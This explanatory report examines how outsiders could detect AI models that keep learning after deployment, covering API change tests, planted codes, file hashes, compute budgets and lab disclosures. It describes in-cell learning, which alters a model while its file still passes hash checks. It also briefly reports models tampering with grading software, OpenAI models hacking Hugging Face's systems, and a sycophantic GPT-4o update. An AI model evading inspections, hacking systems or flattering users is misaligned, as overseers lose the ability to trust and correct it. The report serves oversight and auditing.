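Cursor described its training loops in public, but a company could update a model using data from its use without telling anyone. Someone with only ordinary access can send the same prompts every week and compare the answers. Some services also return token probabilities, which are the model's estimates of how likely several possible next tokens are. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the accessible endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, returned these probabilities. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.

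A model's answers vary even when the model has not changed, so the tester has to show that a difference is larger than chance would produce.

### From test scores to a statistical test

An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. This was partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked to. A large drop in a score can come from a change in how a model answers, without any loss of ability. Chen and colleagues also knew that they were comparing two different versions, whereas a tester looking for unannounced changes doesn't know whether the model has changed.

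*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns the comparison into a formal test. Let P(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the service gives answer *y* to prompt *x* at the start, and Q(*y* | *x*) the same probability later. The null hypothesis is that P = Q for every prompt in the test.

The tester collects a set of answers at each date and measures how alike two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where their characters match. The statistic is

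D = (average similarity among old answers) + (average similarity among new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new).

If nothing has changed, a new answer resembles an old one as much as it resembles another new one, and D is close to zero. Suppose old answers match each other in 40% of positions, new answers match each other in 44%, and old answers match new ones in 30%. Then D = 0.40 + 0.44 − (2 × 0.30) = 0.24. To see whether 0.24 is unusually large, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random piles, recalculates D, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of at least 0.24, the tester concludes that the service has changed.

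In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical case of compression or watermarking 77.4% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from those produced by Meta's published weights. The models were supposed to be fixed, and nothing suggests that any had learned from use.

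If a service runs an open model, a tester can compare it against a trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related test that ranks each answer against the probabilities from a copy the tester runs. Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones.

### Cheaper tests for smaller changes

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made frequent checks affordable. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and average the log probabilities over repeated requests. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

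Adapter training is much harder to detect than ordinary training. In a small Qwen model, one step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training. This limits detection where it may be needed, because adapters are a cheap way to give each customer separate weights.

Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They found none across 19 OpenAI endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The method does not identify the cause of a change.

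*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for token probabilities. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, so either can appear. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. The tester finds these prompts by sending many random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer.

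The researchers then sent five of these prompts three times each at every check. If the tied answers are still equally likely, three answers to a prompt agree by chance one time in four. All five prompts would get unanimous answers in only about one check in a thousand (1/4⁵ = 1/1,024), so a run of unanimous answers is good evidence that something has changed. In 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. The provider's changelog explained one of them, which had switched from one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

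These alarms are better at detecting occasional jumps than constant learning. In the 2025 monitoring, an endpoint triggered an alarm only if its answers changed far more than usual from one day to the next. If a model's weights changed every five hours, as Composer's did, the usual daily variation would already include the learning, and the alarm might never go off. A better test for continual learning would keep the first week's answers as a fixed reference and check whether later answers move steadily further from them.

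### Other reasons a service changes

Even a clear change is weak evidence of learning, because providers alter their services for many ordinary reasons. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish changes to the model, changes to the system around it, and differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the interface that other software uses. The examples below come from their study and the 2026 paper on tied prompts.

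| What changed | Example | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the provider's standing instructions to the model | Modified instructions caused three incidents with Grok on X in 2025 | Use the API, where the tester can write the instructions |
| Compression, which stores weights less precisely to save money | Together AI serves one OpenAI model in a 4-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the format it uses | Compare several providers of the same open model |
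| Routing of requests to different models or servers | Infrastructure faults affected up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in 2025 | Repeat a prompt many times within an hour and look for two distinct kinds of answer |
| A new version under an old name | "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in nineteen months | Test a dated version alongside the general name |

None of these checks is conclusive. For example, a provider can add hidden instructions to API requests, and outsiders have to trust the provider that a dated model name always refers to the same model. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models and found none that let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety report. Six of the nine also had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it.

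Some tests try to identify which model is being served. *KBF* (2026) uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, which one model recalls reliably and another does not. Of 28 unofficial resale endpoints, 7 gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised. The test is good for catching substitutions, but a model that had learned new facts could also fail to match its old profile.

### Testing Claude Fable 5

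The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how routing can distort a measurement. Anthropic's classifiers checked each prompt for certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, before it reached the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers who read only the answers could miss it. The API returned a refusal for flagged prompts unless the tester had arranged for another model to answer.

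Evaluators had to decide whether to count these cases. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI reported 93.18% with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The weights were the same in both cases. A tester who saw only those two scores, a month apart, might well have diagnosed catastrophic forgetting. If Anthropic made the classifiers less strict, scores would rise, and a tester could mistake the increase for learning.

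At launch, Claude Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard for requests about developing advanced AI. The system card, quoted by Willison (2026), listed three methods for making answers to these requests less useful: altered prompts, direct changes to the model's internal activity, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning usually involves an adapter, so a small share of users could have received answers from different weights even though the model had learned nothing from them. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. A day after the release, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, after strong criticism, the company had said it would make the safeguard visible.

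Outsiders can now more easily see when a request is routed to a different model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says each API response names the model that wrote it, and a marker shows where one model took over from another. But for about an hour after a switch, later turns in the conversation can go straight to the second model without that marker. A careful tester would start a new conversation for every prompt and record the named model each time. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company's apps switch models automatically for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, while API customers have to opt in.

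### Planting facts and asking for them back

A tester can get much closer to detecting learning by giving the product information that exists nowhere else. Suppose the tester invents 400 catalogue items, assigns each a random four-digit code, and tells the product 200 of the codes in ordinary conversations. Some weeks later, the tester uses new accounts with memory switched off to ask for each of the 400 codes once.

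With 10,000 possible codes, guessing should produce on average 200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 correct answers for the 200 planted codes. This holds even if the model guesses some codes, such as 1234, more often than others, because the planted codes are random. The chance of at least one correct guess is about 2%, of at least two about one in 5,000, and of at least three about one in 770,000. Three correct answers would be strong evidence that information had passed from the original conversations to the new accounts.

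The codes could have reached the new accounts without entering the model's weights. The accounts might share a workspace, search old chats, or find the codes online, so the tester has to rule out each of these. The 200 codes that the product never received serve as one control. If the new accounts can recover those too, the tester's list has probably leaked. An older dated version of the model is another control, since its weights should not contain codes invented after its release.

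Asking for the same code repeatedly weakens the evidence. With ten independent guesses per code, the expected number of correct guesses by chance rises to 0.2, and three or more would occur in about one in 900 tests. The tester should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance.

A company might also have used the conversations to train an ordinary new version. The delay helps to distinguish the two cases. If the tester plants a new batch every week and each one becomes available to strangers within days, the company is updating weights from use. If all the batches appear together after a big release, a conventional retrain is the better explanation.

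Researchers use a more controlled version of this test to study what models memorise. They put made-up secrets, known as canaries, into training data and then try to extract them from the model. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that the auditor in this setup knows how often each secret appeared and where. An outsider lacks this information and cannot even be sure that the company used the conversations for training.

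A failure to recover any codes is weak evidence that the weights are fixed. The company may filter out strings that look like private data, or the model may have seen each code too few times to memorise it. Training also often teaches the model to predict only its own replies, not the user's messages. The tester can partly get around this by asking the product to repeat each code, so that the code appears in a reply. If each customer has separate weights, the tester would have to ask for the codes from an account in the same organisation, where it is harder to rule out shared notes as the source of a recovered code.

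### Learning that stores no facts

Learning from rewards can change a model a great deal without teaching it any planted codes. The reward for Cursor's Tab, for example, depended on whether programmers accepted its suggestions, so it gave the model no incentive to memorise their code. A weekly planted-code test could therefore have failed to detect any change in Tab, even though its weights changed several times a day.

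To find this kind of learning, a tester has to measure habits. For a product like Tab, the tester could replay the same unfinished code each week and count how often Tab makes a suggestion. *AgentProv* (2026) examines another habit, an agent's choice of tools, using a statistical test related to Gao and colleagues' test.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a method that reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Two of the test sets, covering self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, each had 30 questions in six wordings, and a third used harmful requests. Kaplan first compared two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. He then tested copies of two small models that had been fine-tuned on medical advice, a known share of which was harmful.

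One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering. Its answers looked no different from those of a copy trained only on correct advice until harmful advice made up 90% of its training data. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A test with reasoning on could therefore miss a change in the weights, so testers should try both settings where the product allows it.

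A change in a model's habits doesn't show that users caused it, because a new system prompt can have the same effect. In principle, an experiment could settle this. Testers would pick one of two harmless habits by coin flip, approve of it from many accounts, and see whether the model also adopts it with other users. But a product like Tab has so many users that a few hundred testers would barely influence the model. Steering a product that other people rely on is also hard to justify. The company could run the experiment much better on a small, separate group of users.

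### A changed model with an unchanged file

Evaluators may be able to avoid this uncertainty by checking the model's file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight changes the hash. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a hash, so an evaluator can check later whether the file is the same.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, report a method that lets a model learn while its shipped file stays exactly the same. It relies on the rounding in compressed models. A 4-bit file can store only 16 different values for each weight, multiplied by a scale shared among a group of weights. Suppose the file stores a weight as 0.20 and the nearest alternatives are 0.10 and 0.30. Anything between 0.15 and 0.25 would round to 0.20. Liu and colleagues call this range a cell, and they train the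 model by moving each weight within its cell:

weight in use = stored weight + M × tanh(*u*).

Training adjusts *u*, while M limits how far the weight can move, in this case to just under 0.05. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the weight cannot leave its cell. If training moves the weight to 0.23, it still rounds to 0.20. The offsets go into a separate file, and deleting that file restores the original model.

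This method taught published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models 83–99% of a collection of real facts, but the amount it can teach is limited. When one 8-billion-weight model learned six tasks in sequence, its score on a task just after learning it fell from 0.761 for the first task to 0.376 for the last. The researchers also re-rounded the weights after every second task to make more room, and this did change the file.

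A matching hash therefore shows only that the files it covers are the same. Ordinary adapters already passed this check because they leave the base file unchanged. In-cell learning also defeats a stricter check, in which an inspector rounds the weights in use again and compares the result with the original. A sound inspection would have to cover everything the server loads, including offsets and adapters, and confirm that the server uses those files. Behavioural tests are still useful because, as Liu and colleagues stress, the updated model is a different function from the original. Planted codes would be a particularly suitable test for in-cell learning, which has already stored facts successfully.

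### What each test can establish

| Test | What a positive result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompts or token probabilities | Something in the service changed | Small adapter updates; steady change, if the reference keeps moving |
| Planted codes | Information from use reached the weights, if the tester has ruled out leaks | Learning from rewards; separate weights for each customer |
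| Repeated tests of habits | Behaviour changed | The cause; changes that reasoning hides |
| File hashes | A file changed | Updates stored in another file |

The planted-code test is the only one of these that can give an outsider fairly direct evidence of learning from use. Combining it with frequent change detection would strengthen that evidence. If the model repeatedly became able to produce planted codes soon after a detected change, ordinary maintenance would be a poor explanation.

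Outsiders could not tell from a model's responses who directed its learning. If an engineer, a fixed script or the model itself chose the same thousand training examples and used the same training procedure, the resulting weights would be the same, and no prompt could reveal which of them had made the choice. A script that selects failed tasks for training would make a model improve fastest where it used to fail, which might look like self-directed learning. The model's account of its own training could also be wrong, so an investigator would need the company's training records.

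## Would computing budgets reveal the shift?

Updating a model's weights takes computation, which costs money. A company's accounts can become public even when its training records stay private, so the spending on heavy learning from use might show up there first. This depends on how much of its use the model trains on and how finely the accounts break down spending.

### Where the computing goes

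AI companies use computing to train the models they release (final training runs), to run experiments and do other research, and to serve users (inference). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) combines stock-market filings with estimates of training costs to separate final runs from the rest of research and development (R&D).

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final training runs |
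|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, AI-generated training data and models the companies never released. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

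Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for R&D and $2.7 billion on computing for serving. Epoch based both figures on press reports, and it inferred the serving figure from a reported profit margin.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing gives better totals than the older press estimates, but its coarser breakdown makes it less useful here. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the company's computing costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts them at nearly $10 billion for the third. Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that the filing's revenue-to-compute figures include the training of new models as well as serving. The filing also omits how many tokens the models processed and what each one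 cost, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*.

Even a clear split between R&D and serving compute would not separate learning from use. R&D includes a lot of inference, because researchers generate training data with models and use coding agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. A company could also reasonably classify a loop like Composer's either as research, because it improves the model, or as a cost of running the product.

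### How large the signal would be

Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as serving one. If a model uses N weights for a given token (its active weights), serving that token takes about 2N operations, because each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training starts with the same 2N operations. The system then works backwards through the network, using another 2N to calculate how the error depends on each layer's output and 2N more to calculate how it depends on each weight, for a total of about 6N.

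Suppose a company trains on a fraction *f* of the tokens it serves, and goes over them *k* times. For each token served, it spends 2N on serving and 6N*fk* on learning. Learning's share of the combined total is

6*fk* / (2 + 6*fk*).

N cancels out, so the share does not depend on the model's size. The table gives the result for a single pass (*k* = 1), with two variations.

| Share of served tokens trained on | Ordinary training | Adapter training | Ordinary training, if it uses chips three times as efficiently as serving |
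|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 23% | 17% | 9% |
| 100% | 75% | 67% | 50% |

These are shares of serving and learning combined, but a company's whole budget also includes research. On the 2025 estimates for Anthropic, training on 1% of tokens would have added 3% to a serving bill of $2.7 billion. That is about $80 million, or 1.2% of all the computing Anthropic paid for that year. In You's analysis, Anthropic's computing bill is growing about fourfold a year, which is 1.2% every three days, so nobody could detect learning on this scale from a public total.

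Training on every token would be much harder to hide. If an operation cost the same in training as in serving, one pass over all of Anthropic's tokens in 2025 would have cost about $8 billion, more than its whole computing bill. But if training used the chips three times as efficiently, the cost would fall to $2.7 billion, leaving $1.4 billion of the R&D budget for everything else. By these estimates, learning from every token in 2025 was very unlikely, but not quite ruled out.

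A loop with Composer's rhythm would cost far less. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars with the formula

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Cursor collects billions of tokens in each five-hour round. If a company trains a model with 100 billion active weights on 5 billion tokens per round, each round takes 3 × 10²¹ operations. On chips that cost $2 an hour and run at 10% of a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a round costs about $17,000 and a year of rounds costs roughly $30 million. That is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's current annualized spending on computing. A company could retrain a popular product several times a day without visibly affecting accounts of that size.

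### Assumptions that move the result

The formula assumes that the company serves and trains the same model, and that each served token needs the full 2N operations. It ignores the extra work of attending to long inputs. Coding agents often resend the same files, and a provider can store the intermediate results instead of recomputing them. Storing them reduces the computation per served token and raises learning's share of the total.

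Differences in how efficiently the chips work have the opposite effect. Models generate answers one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training reaches 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and that reinforcement learning reaches less, because much of it is generating answers. These efficiencies also change over time. Epoch AI finds that capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while general computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If serving keeps getting cheaper relative to training, training's share of spending could rise even if models learn no more than before.

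Adapters save less computation than their small size suggests. The error signal still has to pass back through the frozen model, so training takes about 4N operations per token instead of 6N, where N is the model's parameter count. Adapters avoid only the 2N operations needed to compute gradients for the frozen weights, although they also need much less memory.

With reinforcement learning, the extra computation depends on where the attempts come from. In live learning, the model has already produced the answer for a user, so the formula roughly holds. In practice sessions, the company has to generate the attempts too. If a model makes 16 attempts of equal length at a problem and trains only on the best one, generation takes 32N operations for each token it trains on, and learning takes 6N. About 84% of the computation is inference, so a regulator who metered only training steps would miss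 most of it.

Choosing what to learn from also requires inference. Suppose a separate judge model, a tenth the size of the main model, reads every conversation. It would need about 0.2N operations per served token, while training the main model on the best 1% of tokens would add only 0.06N per served token. Selection would then take more than three times as much computing as training. Most of the extra computing in a system that directs its own learning could therefore be inference, which forecasters associate with frozen models.

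Gradient-free edits, like those in Fan and colleagues' model, are the hardest for the formula to capture because they have no training step to count. For designs like Titans, which update a small memory network while processing input, the computing used for serving would include the computing used for learning.

### The cost of giving each user separate weights

Personal weights might seem easier to detect because they interfere with batching, which helps companies serve models cheaply. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore process many users' requests together, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each user.

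A machine that reads 10 terabytes a second can read a model with 100 billion weights, all active and stored in one byte each, in a hundredth of a second. If 100 users share the weights, one reading produces a token for each of them. If each user has a full personal copy, the machine has to read 10 terabytes to produce those 100 tokens, which takes a second. Serving becomes a hundred times slower, and a million users would need 100 petabytes of storage for their copies.

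Adapters avoid most of this. The common type, LoRA, leaves a large matrix of weights *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*. For an input *x*, the layer computes

output = *xW* + (*xA*)*B*.

If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains 67 million weights. If the thin dimension is 16, *A* and *B* together have about 262,000. A model of this size might have 80 layers with four such matrices each, so a full adapter would have 84 million weights and take up 168 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Adapters for a million users would take up 168 terabytes, and adapters for a billion users would take up 168 petabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, each user's adapter would cost about a third of a cent a month to store.

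Systems that serve many adapters together compute *xW* for the whole batch at once, since all users share *W*, and then add each user's own (*xA*)*B* with software written for many small calculations. S-LoRA, a research system from 2023, keeps the adapters in a machine's ordinary memory and copies only those in current use to the chip, so one chip can serve thousands of them. In the example above, 100 users with 100 different adapters would add 17 gigabytes to a read of 100 gigabytes. Serving would slow by about a sixth, which a customer might not notice.

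Updating the adapters costs more than storing them. For someone who exchanges a million tokens a month with the model, one training pass takes 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or a little over $2 at the speed and price used for the Composer-like loop. Testing each new adapter on 1,000 questions, at 2,000 tokens per question, takes the same amount of computing. If the adapter changed every week, the tests would cost about $10 a month, half the price of a typical $20 subscription. A company might well save money by testing only a sample of its users' adapters, or testing each one less thoroughly. Cost is a reason to expect personal weights in expensive business products first, but it wouldn't keep them out of the mass market for long.

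### Hardware, prices and accounting categories

Since computing totals are so uninformative, a forecaster might look for more specific traces, such as training hardware installed beside serving hardware, which would make it quicker to move new weights into a product. But Cursor and Fireworks showed that a company can send only the differences between checkpoints, even to distant machines. Companies also have a good reason to put the two together for ordinary reinforcement learning, which alternates between generating answers and training on them.

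It is also hard to tell from outside what a chip is being used for. Forlini reports that Anthropic built software to divide its workloads among four families of chips across several cloud providers. The same building could be used to train a model at night and serve it during the day. The owner of a data centre also may not be the company using it. Epoch AI notes, for example, that SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

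Prices for customised models are easier to follow. A provider that needs a separate copy of the model for each customer has to charge for dedicated machines, while one that serves adapters in shared batches can charge close to its standard rate. A shrinking premium would suggest that personal weights had become cheaper to serve. It would not show that those weights kept changing, because customers who tune a model only once would pay the lower premium too. Recurring charges for training on a customer's continuing use would be better evidence, though a provider could easily include them in a subscription price.

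Accounting categories might eventually be the most revealing of these. If a company began to count training as a cost of delivering its service, that would suggest the product needs regular weight updates to work as sold. The change would also lower its reported gross margin, but margins move for many other reasons. Strauss and O'Reilly attribute Anthropic's swing from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million in one quarter mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Anthropic is also leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion worth through Broadcom. It used to record most computing costs as cloud capacity became available, but it accounts for these leases more like investments. A jump in a line of the accounts could therefore reflect only the switch to leasing.

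The growth of reinforcement learning before release is the most important innocent explanation, because even at a laboratory that serves only frozen models, it could produce almost all the same signs: more inference inside R&D, mixed hardware, and training that never seems to stop. Competition also encourages constant training. According to Lorica, models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which gives the company a strong reason to always be training a successor.

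A direct count of the tokens from use that went into updating deployed models, as a share of all tokens served, would be far more useful than any of these traces. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed the allocation of computing as one of three measures to help the public follow AI development. Such a measure would reveal the shift much better if it had a separate line for updates to deployed models, and if that line included the inference used to choose and test those updates.

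## What do laboratories and regulators disclose about post-deployment learning?

A laboratory could answer much of the question in one sentence by stating whether the weights behind a model's name stay the same until it announces a new version. That sentence belongs most naturally in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, tests and risks. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that the tests behind these documents are designed on the assumption that a model will not change after release, or will change only if a user deliberately fine-tunes it. That assumption does not commit a company to keeping the weights fixed, and the companies' wording varies a good deal.

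### Promises, admissions and silence

The firmest wording is in documentation for programmers. Anthropic has told its API customers that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. This implies that use doesn't alter the weights of models with dated names, but it doesn't cover whatever model an app serves under a general name.

Google has come closer to acknowledging that a model may change while keeping its name. In its model cards for Gemini 2.5, it wrote that it might update the cards, for example "as the model is improved or revised". It did not indicate how often such changes would happen or whether users' conversations would feed into them.

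Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the company's tests as "pre-deployment evaluations". The phrase indicates when the tests took place, not whether the weights will stay fixed afterwards, so a forecaster should record it as no disclosure. Anthropic added a changelog to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after publishing the card in June. The entries include corrected figure labels, American spellings and a revised account of the safeguards on AI development work. A changelog would be a good place to record weight changes too, but the absence of such entries would be weak evidence that the weights had stayed fixed unless the company had committed to recording changes there.

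Laboratories can also train a model on user feedback without disclosing it at the time. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings had helped change the model's weights while its name stayed the same, and the public learned about the reward because the result was bad. On the grid this was still a conventional retrain, since staff chose the reward and approved the release.

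OpenAI now describes its checks more fully. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring after release could catch a model that had drifted. But Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that developers calibrate monitors on the released checkpoint. If the model then kept learning, a monitor could flag inputs the model had since learned to handle, or miss new failures.

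### What makes a company test again

The large laboratories also publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Several versions have included triggers for new tests. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after a sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered significant changes in how it deployed a model, and small updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability.

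The calendar triggers suit continual learning best. If a loop gradually weakened a model's refusals without making it more capable, it might never set off a capability trigger, but the six-month trigger would still apply. However, calendar triggers are slow. At Composer's pace of one update every five hours, a company could release about 440 updates in three months and 880 in six.

Each update has to be compared with a fixed reference, because comparing it only with the previous update can miss gradual change. Anthropic assessed Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, reasoning that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk and that Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties". This is sensible for a single release. But if a model were updated every five hours, and each update lowered its refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points without anyone noticing, the rate could be 17.5 points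 lower after a year.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports critic Nathan Calvin's objection that the third version drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects that a separate "frontier compliance framework" sets no binding rules for models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both documents as necessary for flexibility.

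Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on coverage dates, unreleased models and the review before internal use. A report issued on a schedule suits a changing model better than one tied to a release, because it is due even when nothing has been released.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, may produce the most useful wording for a forecaster. Since January 2026 it has required developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a report. A large developer that kept training a model after deployment would have to address those updates in its explanation or define "substantially" so that no single update qualified, and either choice would be informative.

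### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

The frameworks treat a model's influence over training mainly as part of automating AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, which people still supervised. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian-language account, *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, that Claude also collaborated with staff on about 90% of their work, and that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the same time.

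The share probably did rise, since even generous ratings could hardly make a flat trend look like an increase from under 1% to 26%. The 26% figure is less certain, because the raters came from the same family of models as the model doing the work, and because the share depends on how one counts "work". If Claude led 260 of 1,000 tasks, but each of its tasks would have taken a person one hour and each of the others four, its share by time would be only 8%.

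Even an exact figure would reveal little about whether deployed models are changing themselves. The full headline of *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* specifies work "building its next AI models", so the research changes the weights of those models, not the deployed ones. Anthropic similarly defines recursive self-improvement as a system designing and developing its own successor, and adds, "We are not there yet."

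AI-led research and learning in service could still overlap, because the 30,000 agents are themselves models in service inside Anthropic. If Anthropic retrained them every night on that day's work, and they chose what to learn from it, self-directed learning would be happening inside the company before any customer saw it. There is no public sign that this happens. But an early case could well look like this, because a laboratory's staff can judge the results better than most customers can, and the company bears the consequences of mistakes. SB 53 requires large developers to send a state emergency-services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries do not go to the public.

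Models could also influence their training without permission, for example by tampering with the software that grades them. Anthropic's August report describes sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed environment, and monitoring during training. Сизов reports that OpenAI paused some training after discovering that its models had hacked into the startup Hugging Face's systems. A company that discloses such an incident is reporting a failure of control, which is different from announcing a product that directs its own learning.

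### What outside reviewers make of company evidence

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times. The reviews cover risk and the speed of research, not learning after deployment, but they are the best available check on how far to trust what a laboratory says about itself.

In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also gave less weight to the survey because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

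In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August report on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was indeed low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did not.

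A deeper assessment by METR followed on 5 November. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR's reviewers disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it needed to protect information that could help rival developers.

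Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, shows how much the wording of a public report can matter. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible but gave readers a rather different impression. The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed that threshold already.

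Anthropic announced on 15 October that six staff at the evaluator METR were getting nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, according to the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. With this access, reviewers could check training records to see who or what had chosen the examples for an update. METR can also disclose whether a conclusion depends on redacted material, so even a heavily redacted finding that a deployed model was choosing its own training examples would be strong evidence.

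*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that evidence about automated AI research across the industry depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Evidence about learning after deployment also depends almost entirely on such releases, and companies have released less about it.

### Legal routes to disclosure

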